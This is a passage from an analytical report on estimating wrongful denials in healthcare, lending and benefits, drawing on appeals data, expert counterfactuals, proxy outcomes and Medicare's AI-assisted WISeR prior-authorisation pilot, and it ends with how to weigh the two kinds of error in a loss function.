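Medicaid covers people on low incomes, and Marketplace plans are sold under the Affordable Care Act. The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be real, because the 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests. Insurers also only had to publish percentages. A 67% success rate could come from 100 appeals or 100,000, so an auditor can't calculate a lower limit without the number of appeals.

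The table also doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers make the worst initial decisions. If one of these insurers upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this may lead insurers to review first appeals more carefully. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, only 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022.

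### Asking experts what would have happened

An auditor looking for wrongful denials rather than improper ones can ask experts for their opinions on how each case would have turned out. The most thorough attempt at this concerns patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors expect no recovery, the family often agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction.

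Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, reviewed 1,431 deaths after cardiac arrest at one US centre. They included patients who died after doctors limited treatment, and some who died of organ failure or a further arrest, where doctors might also have limited it. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 studied each case by video, with the original brain scans, and separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

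| Experts' estimates of the chance of recovery | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 | 36.2% |
| Some below 1%, some at 1% or more | 686 | 47.9% |
| All at 1% or more | 227 | 15.9% |

In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert estimated the chance of recovery at 1% or more. This does not mean that 63.8% of the patients would have recovered. If all 913 of those patients had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered. With a threshold of 10%, the share falls to 14.2%. The share also depends on the size of the panel. If each expert independently had a 30% chance of giving an optimistic answer, three experts would produce at least one such answer 66% of the time, and five would do so 83% of the time.

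The researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, with their outcomes hidden, to see whether the experts' estimates were realistic. This check is sensible but incomplete, because those patients' doctors had continued treatment. An expert who judges them well may still misjudge the patients whose doctors stopped it.

How developers use such opinions can greatly change a model's advice. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained ten models on data from 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had unknown outcomes because doctors withdrew life support. The models differed only in how they handled those unknown outcomes. On patients with known outcomes, they performed almost identically, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927. The table shows how often four of them predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less, a level at which doctors often consider withdrawing treatment.

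| How the model handled unknown outcomes in training | Withdrawn patients given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Left these patients out | 30.1% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one | 23.4% |
| Used the most optimistic of three experts | 0.6% |

Part of the gap arises because the researchers converted each expert's answer to the top of its range, so "1% to 5%" became 5%, which raised the last model's predictions. But the models also ranked patients differently, so rescaling the predictions would not make them match. For about a fifth of the withdrawn patients, one model predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%.

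*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* treats the experts' answers as beliefs and reports two separate scores, one for accuracy on patients with known outcomes and one for distance from the experts' average answer on the rest. A model trained only on known outcomes had an AUC of 0.882 and differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points. A model trained to match the experts closely had nearly the same AUC, 0.884, but differed from them by an average of 5 points.

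The second model achieved that agreement but predicted known cases less accurately. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities on those cases, was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model and 0.25 for predicting 50% for everybody. The second model had learned to give low chances to nearly everyone, including patients who recovered. A lender that asked loan officers to label its old rejections would face the same choice, with no way to find out which model was right about the people it had rejected.

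### Test cases with known answers

When a decision depends on written rules, an auditor can also invent applicants whose eligibility follows from those rules, then count how many eligible ones the system refuses. Invented cases can cover rare combinations of facts that a random sample of 150 denials might miss.

For *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) wrote 225 such cases to test language models on chained exceptions. For example, a rule might require 20 weeks of work, unless the applicant was ill, unless the illness began before the job, unless the employer knew about it. An applicant with ten weeks of work and an illness that began before the job is eligible if her employer knew about it, but a reader who stops before the last exception will refuse her. The cases covered two UK immigration requirements, an invented law on spacecraft and an invented building insurance policy.

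Every error the researchers observed in March 2026 was a wrongful refusal, either of an eligible person or of a valid claim. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. The researchers reran the seven missed cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. A prompt that told the model to check each exemption separately cut wrongful refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

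Most of these errors soon disappeared. When the researchers repeated the test in April, the error rate on the spacecraft cases had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name had not changed. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100%, also under an unchanged name. Some later tests also produced wrongful approvals. Both models now have successors, so the results are poor evidence about current systems. They are still a good reason to rerun test cases regularly, because a provider can improve or worsen a model without announcing the change.

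The researchers work for Aethis, a company that sells an alternative in which a language model helps write the rules as code and conventional software applies them. Their product scored 225 out of 225, which was expected because the answer key came from the same formal version of the rules.

A system's failure rate on invented cases can differ from its failure rate among real applicants. Suppose a system wrongly denies 10% of eligible people with chained exceptions and no other eligible people. If people with chained exceptions make up 2% of eligible applicants, the system wrongly denies 0.2% of all eligible applicants. An auditor needs real applications to learn how common each kind of case is. A low overall rate can also hide a serious problem for the small group affected.

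### When reviewers share the system's misreading

Audits, appeals and test cases all compare a decision with somebody's understanding of the rules or the evidence. If that understanding contains the same error as the system, the error will go unnoticed.

Suppose an insurer covers a scan after six weeks of physiotherapy, but its software and reviewers both follow a training manual that wrongly requires the weeks to be consecutive. Of 1,000 denials, 100 are improper because the software overlooked notes in the file, and another 150 because it rejected patients who completed six weeks with a gap. The reviewers will catch the first kind of error but not the second, so their audit will put the improper rate at about 10% when it is 25%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this underestimate.

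Appeals to the same reviewers would fail the same way. Even if all 250 patients appealed, the insurer would reverse only 100 denials. 100 would still be a correct lower limit, but the audit and the appeals would seem to confirm each other. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a shared misreading can keep their check from detecting a problem in this way, and that tuning a system on the same cases auditors use can produce similar false reassurance.

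An audit that gathers new facts can still miss a wrongful denial. Investigators in the unemployment programme can interview the claimant and discover that the file was wrong. But they work for the state agencies whose denials they check, and the U.S. Department of Labor says their findings reflect the state's law and official written policies. If a written policy misreads the law, an investigator who follows it will probably call the resulting denial proper.

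Experts can share assumptions too. In the cardiac arrest study, experts who worked at the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates of recovery than experts from elsewhere. They may have known the hospital's patients better or absorbed the pessimism there. A language model that reviews its own refusals is an extreme case. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, so a second opinion from the same model would have caught none of those seven errors.

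Reviewers from outside the institution are more likely to notice mistaken decisions. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies that settle disputes between EU users and online platforms handled more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Users chose which disputes to bring, so 52% isn't an error rate for moderation in general, but the platforms' own reviews had left those decisions in place. An auditor can get some of the same benefit by giving outside reviewers the rule and the file, without the original decision or the institution's training manual, and then examining the cases where they disagree with the system.

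## Following people who were denied, delayed or deterred

Some outcomes occur and are recorded whatever the institution decides. A patient whose doctor orders no test may return to hospital with a heart attack, and an applicant whose bank refuses a loan may borrow from another lender. Researchers can link denied cases to hospital, credit or death records to recover some of the outcomes missing from the institution's own files. Unlike a second review of the file, this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the rules.

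### Missed heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used later health records to look for heart attacks that emergency doctors had missed. Their data covered 246,265 visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or cardiac catheterisation after 2.9% of visits. Of the patients they tested, 14.6% later had a stent or bypass, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

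Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict positive results from what the hospital knew when a patient arrived, then applied it to patients outside its training data. Taken at face value, its predictions implied 2,738 positive results among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found. The researchers considered this implausible. For patients with a stored ECG, adding the ECG to the model lowered the predicted risk in 97.5% of cases. Doctors had seen the ECGs, so they had good reasons for many of their decisions.

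The researchers therefore used the model only to sort patients by risk, and counted major cardiac events among the untested patients over the next 30 days. A major cardiac event meant a late diagnosis of heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%.

| Untested patients | Share of all untested patients | Cardiac event within 30 days |
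|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.1% |
| Highest predicted risk | 0.15% | 15.6% |
| Next highest | 0.75% | 6.8% |

Doctors were right not to test most of these people. But the groups with rates clearly above 2% made up 6.9% of untested patients.

To check whether doctors had recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail to treat, the researchers removed everyone who had received an ECG or a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. Doctors order these cheap tests at the slightest suspicion of a heart problem. In the highest-risk group, 4.3% of the untested patients without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a troponin test still had a cardiac event. Doctors apparently hadn't suspected a heart problem in these patients.

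A further check compared hospital shifts that sent more patients for testing with shifts that sent fewer, much as other studies compare lenient and strict judges. Among the highest-risk fifth of patients, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third. Better general care on those shifts is a less likely explanation, because it should have helped lower-risk patients too, and there was no significant effect on patients overall.

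The study gives strong evidence that doctors missed some heart attacks, but it doesn't establish how many. Depending on the assumptions, the number of extra patients worth testing was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number doctors did test. Doctors also ordered many tests of little value, with 62% costing more than $150,000 per year of life saved. An insurer that simply made doctors test less would reduce this waste but would probably also increase missed heart attacks.

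### What a substitute outcome can miss

A cardiac event is a *proxy*, an outcome that stands in for the one the researcher can't observe. Some patients with a blocked artery have no event within 30 days, and some patients without one die of other causes. Let r be the event rate in a group, μ the rate it would have without any blockages, and ζ the extra risk from an untreated blockage. The share of patients with a blockage is then

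b = (r − μ) / ζ

The two riskiest groups in the table had a combined event rate of 8.3%. If μ was 1% and an untreated blockage raised the risk by 50 percentage points, about 15% of these patients had a blockage. If it raised the risk by only 25 points, about 29% did. The true event rate may be higher, because the hospital's records include non-fatal events only if the patient returned to the same health system.

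In lending, the natural proxy is repayment of other debts. Suppose a lender denies 3,000 applicants, and credit reports show that 1,200 of them soon got a similar loan elsewhere and 1,020 of those repaid it. If these borrowers would have done the same with the first lender, at least 1,020 of the denials were wrongful. The number could be as high as 2,820, because nobody knows whether the other 1,800 applicants would have repaid. If the second lenders chose the better risks, at most 85% of the 1,800 would have repaid, which lowers the maximum to 2,550.

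*How Costly is Noise?* took this approach and found higher default rates among rejected applicants. This is evidence that lenders had some skill, but it doesn't show that every rejection was correct. The denial can also distort the proxy. An applicant who could have afforded a bank loan at 10% may default on the 40% loan he takes instead, which makes the bank's refusal look justified.

### Using a known rate for the whole population

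Sometimes a researcher knows how common an outcome is among everyone, but not among the people an institution denied. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 6,650 approved cases went well. If 85% of all 10,000 would have gone well, then 8,500 − 6,650 = 1,850 denials were wrongful. Each percentage point of error in the 85% changes that number by 100.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, built this idea into a model of breast cancer risk. They used data on 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of those. National statistics suggested a rate of about 2% for all the women, so the rate among the untested ones should be

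(2% − 51% × 3%) / 49% ≈ 1%

Their model assigns each woman a risk based on recorded features and an unrecorded one, and makes her chance of being tested depend partly on that risk. It uses two constraints, the 2% and an assumption that some features affect testing only through risk. The researchers let age, genetics, race and socioeconomic status also influence testing directly, because screening policy and unequal access to care could make them affect testing for reasons other than risk.

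Without the 2% constraint, the model predicted that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. The constraint corrected this mistake, which arose because few women under 50 have routine mammograms in the UK, so the younger women whom doctors tested were unusually likely to have cancer.

The researchers checked their predictions on untested women who attended a follow-up visit. Doctors had diagnosed cancer during the follow-up period in 4.1% of women in the highest fifth of predicted risk, compared with 1.6% of those in the lowest. This is encouraging, though women who return for follow-up may differ from those who don't.

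The estimate for untested women is sensitive to the assumed rate for all the women. If that rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the rate among the untested would double to about 2%. National cancer statistics count only diagnosed cases, so they may be too low, and UK Biobank participants are volunteers who may not resemble the country as a whole. A lender would find this method even harder to use, because national default rates cover people who got loans, not everyone who applied.

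### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Many of the earlier methods don't work when the software applies a strict cut-off, but the cut-off allows another comparison. If it is set at 620, the software denies an applicant who scores 619 and approves one who scores 620, though the two are nearly identical. If a later outcome is on record for both, the difference in that outcome measures the effect of the decision. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity*.

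Suppose a lender with a cut-off of 620 finances vehicles for work, and payroll records show who has a job a year later.

1. Take the applicants within 20 points of the cut-off. Say that 58% of those below it have jobs, and 70% of those above it.
2. Measure how employment changes with the score on each side. Say that it rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point of score.
3. Extend both trends to 620. The lower group averages 610, so its trend reaches 60%. The upper group averages 630, so its trend falls to 68%.
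4. Subtract. The loan raises employment by 8 percentage points, not 12.

If staff sometimes overrule the software, so that approvals jump by only 80 percentage points at the cut-off, the effect of a loan is 8 / 0.8 = 10 points.

The comparison fails if people can manipulate their scores. An unusually large number of applicants at exactly 620 would suggest that staff are raising favoured applicants' scores to meet the cutoff. It also fails if something else changes at the same score, as the share of defendants with felony convictions did in Albright's study of Kentucky bail.

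Even a sound comparison applies only to people near the cut-off. If the effect is 8 points at 620, it could still be 20 points at 520, where applicants may have no other way to buy a van. It could also be harmful at 520, if most of them would default. The method also can't measure repayment, since applicants below the cut-off have no loan to repay.

### Deferrals and holds

When an institution defers or holds a case, the outcome may still arrive, but late. The final record then says "approved", as if nothing had gone wrong. Here are invented results for 1,000 requests for a treatment:

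| Result | Requests | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at once | 700 | 2 days |
| Deferred, then approved | 200 | 40 days |
| Deferred, then abandoned | 60 | |
| Denied | 40 | 3 days |

The insurer's 4% denial rate doesn't count harm to patients who were approved late. The 200 patients with late approvals waited a combined 8,000 days. If they made three emergency visits per 1,000 days while waiting, and similar patients who were treated promptly made one, the wait caused 16 extra visits.

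The outcome after a late approval also isn't Y(1), the outcome after a prompt approval. A tumour may grow during the delay, so that a treatment that would have worked two months earlier fails. An analyst who records this as an approval that went badly will underestimate the value of approving such cases promptly. Delay can also help a patient, as when back pain goes away during the wait and the procedure is no longer needed.

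There is evidence that waiting for authorisation harms patients. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) describes a 2025 review, covering fields from cancer to paediatrics, that linked the delays to worse health, including lower rates of disease-free survival in cancer care. Ortho Spine News' *First-of-its-kind study* describes a study of spine patients which found that authorisation delayed surgery and prolonged pain without saving the insurer money.

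An audit of deferrals and holds needs measures that approval and denial rates don't provide.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What would make it misleadingly low |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Days from the first request to the treatment or payment; report the median and the slowest tenth | Restarting the clock when someone resubmits, or leaving out open cases |
| Abandonment | Share of requests that end with neither a final denial nor the treatment, minus the share of similar patients who drop out when no approval is needed | Counting these cases as withdrawn by choice |
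| Harm during the wait | Extra emergency visits, new painkiller prescriptions or missed bills per 1,000 days of waiting, compared with similar people who did not wait | Counting only what happens after the decision |
| Deterrence | Fall in first requests, compared with similar places that have no such rule | Looking only at people who applied |

Open cases matter most when a system is new. Suppose an office received its first 100 requests 30 days ago. It has answered 80 of them, in an average of five days, and the other 20 people are still waiting. The average wait is five days if the office counts only the answered requests, but it is already ten days if it counts all 100.

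Surveys are a poor substitute for these measures. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 doctors, 82% said that difficulties with authorisation at least sometimes led patients to abandon treatment, according to Truthout's *The Trump Administration Is Planning to Use AI to Deny Medicare Authorizations*. That includes the 60% of doctors who answered "sometimes", which could mean one patient in five or one in 200.

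### People who never apply

A cautious rule can also discourage people from applying. Suppose doctors send an insurer 1,000 requests a month and it denies 200. The doctors learn which requests usually fail and stop sending 150 of them. The insurer now denies 50 of 850, so its denial rate falls from 20% to about 6%, though 200 patients a month still go without treatment. The insurer has no file on the 150 patients whose requests were never sent, so a reviewer can't reopen their cases.

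Researchers can detect deterrence only by starting from a wider population, such as everyone with a particular diagnosis. They can then compare how many get the treatment in places with and without the rule. That comparison measures the combined effect of denial, delay, abandonment and deterrence, but doesn't separate them.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

A Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) involves all of these problems. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring review of 13 kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include epidural steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot covers traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation, and will run until the end of 2031.

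A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Six technology companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician must review every refusal.

The companies receive a share of the savings from the requests they refuse. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the formula. CMS counts the refusals that no later approval or successful appeal reverses, multiplies that number by the average past payment for the treatment, and subtracts the share of such claims that Medicare previously denied. The company's share can reach 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot.

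For example, suppose an injection costs Medicare $1,000 on average, Medicare used to deny 3% of claims for it, and the company's share is 20%. Each refusal that stands earns the company $194. A poor quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%, according to records that EFF obtained, so the company would still receive at least about $175.

The formula has the selective labels problem because it counts $1,000 of waste both for a patient who didn't need the injection and for one who needed it but gave up after a refusal. CMS takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds, but people appeal only about one denial in nine, at least in Medicare Advantage. The companies earn nothing from patients who never ask for the injection, though Medicare saves money on them.

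### Delays and corrective action

CMS told the companies to answer requests within 72 hours. Records that EFF released show the companies missed this deadline for a significant number of requests in the first months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington State, refused more than it approved.

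Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the deadline. Virtix had earlier said it had not received a corrective action plan, according to Healthcare Dive. The action concerned speed, so it doesn't indicate how many of Virtix's refusals were wrong. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS had also sent queries or requests for corrective action to at least four of the six companies in the first three months.

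Even a company that always met the deadline could leave patients waiting for weeks, because the 72 hours begin again with each resubmission. If a doctor has to submit a request three times and needs ten days to gather more records before each resubmission, the patient waits 29 days, even though the company answered each request in three days.

Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* gives figures for the total wait from a survey of 16 Washington hospitals. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange were taking four to eight weeks. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and the hospitals lose income when treatment is refused, so these figures need checking against Medicare's own data, though they are consistent with the missed deadlines in CMS's records.

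Cantwell also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old whose doctor requested an injection for severe back pain. Virtix refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. A table of final decisions would count his case as an approval, but while he waited he couldn't drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise.

Other patients changed their plans without any refusal. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection, then skipped a further visit that his clinic wanted. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that doctors in Ohio considered giving up a multi-step treatment because reviewers might refuse or delay any step. These accounts show that deterrence is plausible,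 but not how common it is.

### Fewer treatments, for reasons still unknown

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first systematic evidence in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) explains that they used a database of more than 310 million patient records to measure how use of the targeted treatments changed in the six pilot states between 2024–25 and the first half of 2026. They then subtracted the change in the rest of the country.

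Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0%, or about 110 visits a month in an average pilot state, and the other targeted treatments by 19.5%, or about 56 visits. Treatments that Medicare had planned to include in the pilot but left out showed no real drop, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. The approval requirement therefore probably caused the fall, rather than some wider change in the pilot states.

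The two figures add up to roughly 6,000 missing visits in the database across six states over six months. Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

The fall also includes both lost and delayed treatment. Injections were down by about 21% in the first three months and 9% in the next three. Suppose patients in the pilot states would normally get 1,000 injections a quarter, but got 790 and then 910. If 100 of the second quarter's injections went to patients left waiting from the first, only 810 went to new patients, and the pilot was still holding back 19% of new patients' injections. The same totals could also arise if reviewers became faster or doctors learned what paperwork to send.

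### The case for the pilot

Unnecessary treatment also does harm. Needless procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and they cost Medicare money. CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. CBS News cites a government inspector general's warning that spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years. Medical need is hard to accept as the explanation for such a fast rise.

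CMS also points to the pilot's safeguards. The pilot excludes emergency treatment and any care that would be dangerous to delay, and doctors can ask for a faster review. They can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense. CMS audits the companies' decisions and can remove a company that makes too many mistakes. It also plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.

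The strongest evidence for CMS's position comes from an earlier programme that required approval for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys. CMS notes that an evaluation linked patients to later records and found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is the right kind of evidence, but those outcomes may be poor measures of the harm in WISeR, because someone who spends seven weeks in too much pain to leave the house may never go to hospital. CMS says it may also track later surgery and new painkiller prescriptions, which should detect more of this harm.

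The case for the pilot also differs between treatments. A drop in the use of skin substitutes is more likely to be a drop in waste than fewer back injections would be, but the 19.5% figure combines skin substitutes with other treatments such as nerve stimulators.

### Data that would settle the question

CMS could answer much of the question with data that it already holds or could require.

1. A record of every request, with the date of the first submission, each decision and its reason, each resubmission, and the date of any treatment. This would separate lasting refusals from delays and abandoned requests.
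2. Medicare claims, prescriptions and deaths for everyone with a relevant diagnosis, in the pilot states and in similar states, whether or not a doctor made a request. This would include the people whom the pilot deterred.
3. A random sample of refusals for outside clinicians to review without seeing the company's decision. This would estimate the improper denial rate.
4. Regular reports from patients on pain and walking, since claims data don't record either.

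The choice of population matters in the second of these. Suppose 10,000 people in a state would normally get injections, 1,500 of them now go without, and 150 of those end up in an emergency department as a result. A careful study of the 10,000 could detect that 1.5% effect. But the same 150 people are only 0.02% of 800,000 Medicare patients, and a study of that larger group would probably report no effect.

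These data still wouldn't show how refused patients would have fared with treatment. To find out, CMS could approve a random share of borderline refusals and ask all the borderline patients about their pain six weeks later. If 45% of the approved patients and 30% of the refused ones could walk comfortably, approval would have helped a net 15 in every 100. Back injections suit such a test because any benefit should appear within weeks.

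The pilot may already contain something similar. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, according to records EFF released. If it did, those approvals include patients whom the finished software would have refused. CMS could run that software on the old requests and look up what happened to the patients it would refuse. Ohio doctors complained of long waits during the same months, so CMS would first need to establish which requests were approved without review.

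## Turning wrongful denials into a measure of harm

Wrongful denials and bad approvals both do harm, so an institution can't tell whether a cautious default is worth having just by estimating the number of wrongful denials. To compare the two, it has to assign a value to the harm from each kind of error.

### The price that a threshold implies

Suppose a case has a chance p of going well if approved. Let B be the benefit of a good approval, which a wrongful denial forfeits, and let C be the cost of a bad approval. Approving is better on average when

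p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C). A lender that loses $5,000 on a failed loan and earns $500 on a good one should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 91%. If it also counted $4,500 of harm to each good applicant it turned away, the threshold would fall to 50%.

Conversely, a threshold of t implies that one bad approval does as much harm as t / (1 − t) wrongful denials.

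| Threshold for approval | Wrongful denials treated as equal to one bad approval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

A manager who sets the threshold at 95% may never have asked whether one default is as bad as turning away 19 good applicants. The ratios in the table hold only if the score is accurate near the threshold. If applicants with a score of 90% repay 95% of the time, a 90% threshold implies a ratio of 19, not 9. The manager may also have chosen the threshold for an unrelated reason, such as a limit on total lending.

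### Break-even values

In the earlier example, 1,000 to 1,800 of an institution's 3,000 denials were wrongful, depending on how much the reviewers knew that wasn't in the files. Suppose each avoided failure saves $5,000.

| Wrongful denials | Failures avoided | Saving | Break-even loss per wrongful denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 1,800 | 1,200 | $6 million | $3,333 |

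The default stops paying once a wrongful denial costs more than the figure in the last column. Here is the net result for three possible values of that cost:

| Loss from each wrongful denial | If 1,000 were wrongful | If 1,800 were wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $8 million gain | $2.4 million gain |
| $5,000 | $5 million gain | $3 million loss |
| $12,000 | $2 million loss | $15.6 million loss |

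A better count of wrongful denials matters only to people who put the loss from each one between $3,333 and $10,000. Someone who puts it at $2,000 can already accept the default, and someone who puts it at $12,000 can already reject it. Approving a random share of denied cases could make the count more precise and measure what approval does for people's jobs and health, but it couldn't settle how much an applicant's job should weigh against a lender's loss.

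An institution that publishes only "a net gain of $5 million" hides both the count and the value it assumed. If it publishes the two break-even figures instead, readers can judge each for themselves.

Break-even values are more useful when the institution calculates them separately for cases at different distances from the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of 3,000 denials were wrongful, and 700 of those were among the 1,000 cases nearest the threshold. The break-even value is about $2,100 for the nearest cases and $28,300 for the other 2,000. Someone who puts the harm of a wrongful denial at $5,000 would approve the nearest cases and keep denying the rest, even though denying all 3,000 appears worthwhile overall.

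Ben-Michael and colleagues reported their trial of advice to judges in a similar way. They showed for which weights on unnecessary cash bail the results favoured the judges, and for which the results were inconclusive.

### What a single total hides

The $10 million saving goes to the lender, while most of the loss falls on the applicants. The total also doesn't show how unevenly that loss may be spread. Suppose 1,000 wrongful denials cost applicants $4 million altogether. Each applicant might have lost $4,000, or 900 might have borrowed elsewhere at an extra cost of $500 each while the other 100 had no alternative, lost the vehicle they needed for work, and were $35,500 worse off. The default passes the break-even test either way, but in the second case the lender could prevent most of the harm by finding those 100 people.

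Whether the harm can be undone also matters. If holding a transfer for a day costs the customer $20, and each fraud stopped would have cost $5,000, holding transfers saves money overall when more than one in 250 held transfers is fraudulent. That calculation fails for a customer who loses a house because the deposit arrived late. The average cost per hold should therefore be based on measured waiting times and their consequences, with the worst cases reported separately.

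A total based on wrongful denials also omits harm to people who were correctly denied, such as defendants who lose their jobs while in jail.

### Whether refusing should count as much as approving

Suppose a drug regulator approves a medicine that kills a patient, and refuses another that would have saved a patient. Many people consider the first death worse. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) connect this view to the philosophical debate over killing and letting die, and to the medical principle of "do no harm".

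Consent can support the same view. The victim of a released defendant never agreed to the risk, and neither did a shop that loses money to card fraud. But a borrower or patient who applies knowing the risks has agreed to them, so in those cases consent is a reason to approve.

Liability is a weaker argument. Lawsuits and bad publicity do hurt an institution, and it may expect far more of them over its approvals than its refusals. But that difference reflects how easily people can trace the harm, and an untraceable harm can be just as large.

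The main argument against giving refusals less weight is that the distinction between doing and allowing harm assumes a bystander who could leave things alone, and an institution that controls access is not a bystander. A bank that freezes a customer's own money is intervening, as is a judge who jails a defendant, even though each is choosing the cautious option. A lender that declines to lend its own money has a better claim to be merely allowing harm, especially if the applicant can go to a competitor. An insurer falls in between. It doesn't forbid the treatment, but many patients can't pay for it themselves, and they have already paid for the insurance.

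### Putting these views into a loss function

A *counterfactual loss* is a penalty that depends partly on what would have happened under a decision nobody made. A charge for wrongful denials is one example, because it depends on how denied cases would have turned out if approved. Koch and Imai prove that when there are only two options, any counterfactual loss that data can determine ranks rules the same way as some ordinary loss, which depends only on what did happen. If 8,000 cases would go well, charging $4,000 for each one denied gives the same ranking as crediting $4,000 for each one approved, because the total charge and total credit always add up to $32 million. Someone who dislikes penalties for hypothetical outcomes can use the credit instead.

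Giving more weight to causing harm than to failing to prevent it is harder, because it requires knowing how the same person would fare with and without approval. Suppose 60% of applicants would have a job next year if approved, and 50% if denied. Approval might help 10% of applicants and harm nobody, or it might help 50% and harm 40%, for example through debts they can't manage. Even a perfect randomised trial couldn't distinguish between these cases, because it would measure only the two employment rates.

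| Helped by approval | Harmed by approval | Net benefit, equal weights | Harm from approving counts double | Harm from refusing counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| 20% | 10% | +10 | 0 | +30 |
| 50% | 40% | +10 | −30 | +60 |

The unknown split doesn't matter if the two harms have equal weight. If harm from refusing counts double, approval is right in every row, but if harm from approving counts double, the right choice depends on the split, which can't be determined from the trial.

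Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang deal with this by choosing the rule whose worst possible loss, compared with some alternative, is smallest. The choice of alternative can determine the result. Suppose harm from approving counts double. If the alternative is denying everyone, approval could lose 30 points, so the method selects denial. If the alternative is instead approving everyone, the method selects approval, because denial could lose 10 points and approval can't lose any. An institution that treats denial as the natural point of comparison has therefore already favoured caution.

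They applied the method to 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted to examine the heart. On average, the procedure raised deaths within 30 days by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, though it may have saved some patients. A rule that used the procedure on almost nobody could have failed to help up to 25% of patients, and a rule that used it on almost everyone could have harmed up to 30%. With equal weights, the chosen rule could have harmed up to 6% and failed to help just over 18%. The figures for the rules are worst cases, not estimates, and they assume the patient records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and survival.

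The difficulty disappears if approval never harms anyone, as in the first row of the table. Koch and Imai prove that, under this assumption, data can determine any counterfactual loss with a yes-or-no outcome. But the assumption also removes the conflict, since approving causes no harm to weigh against the benefit.

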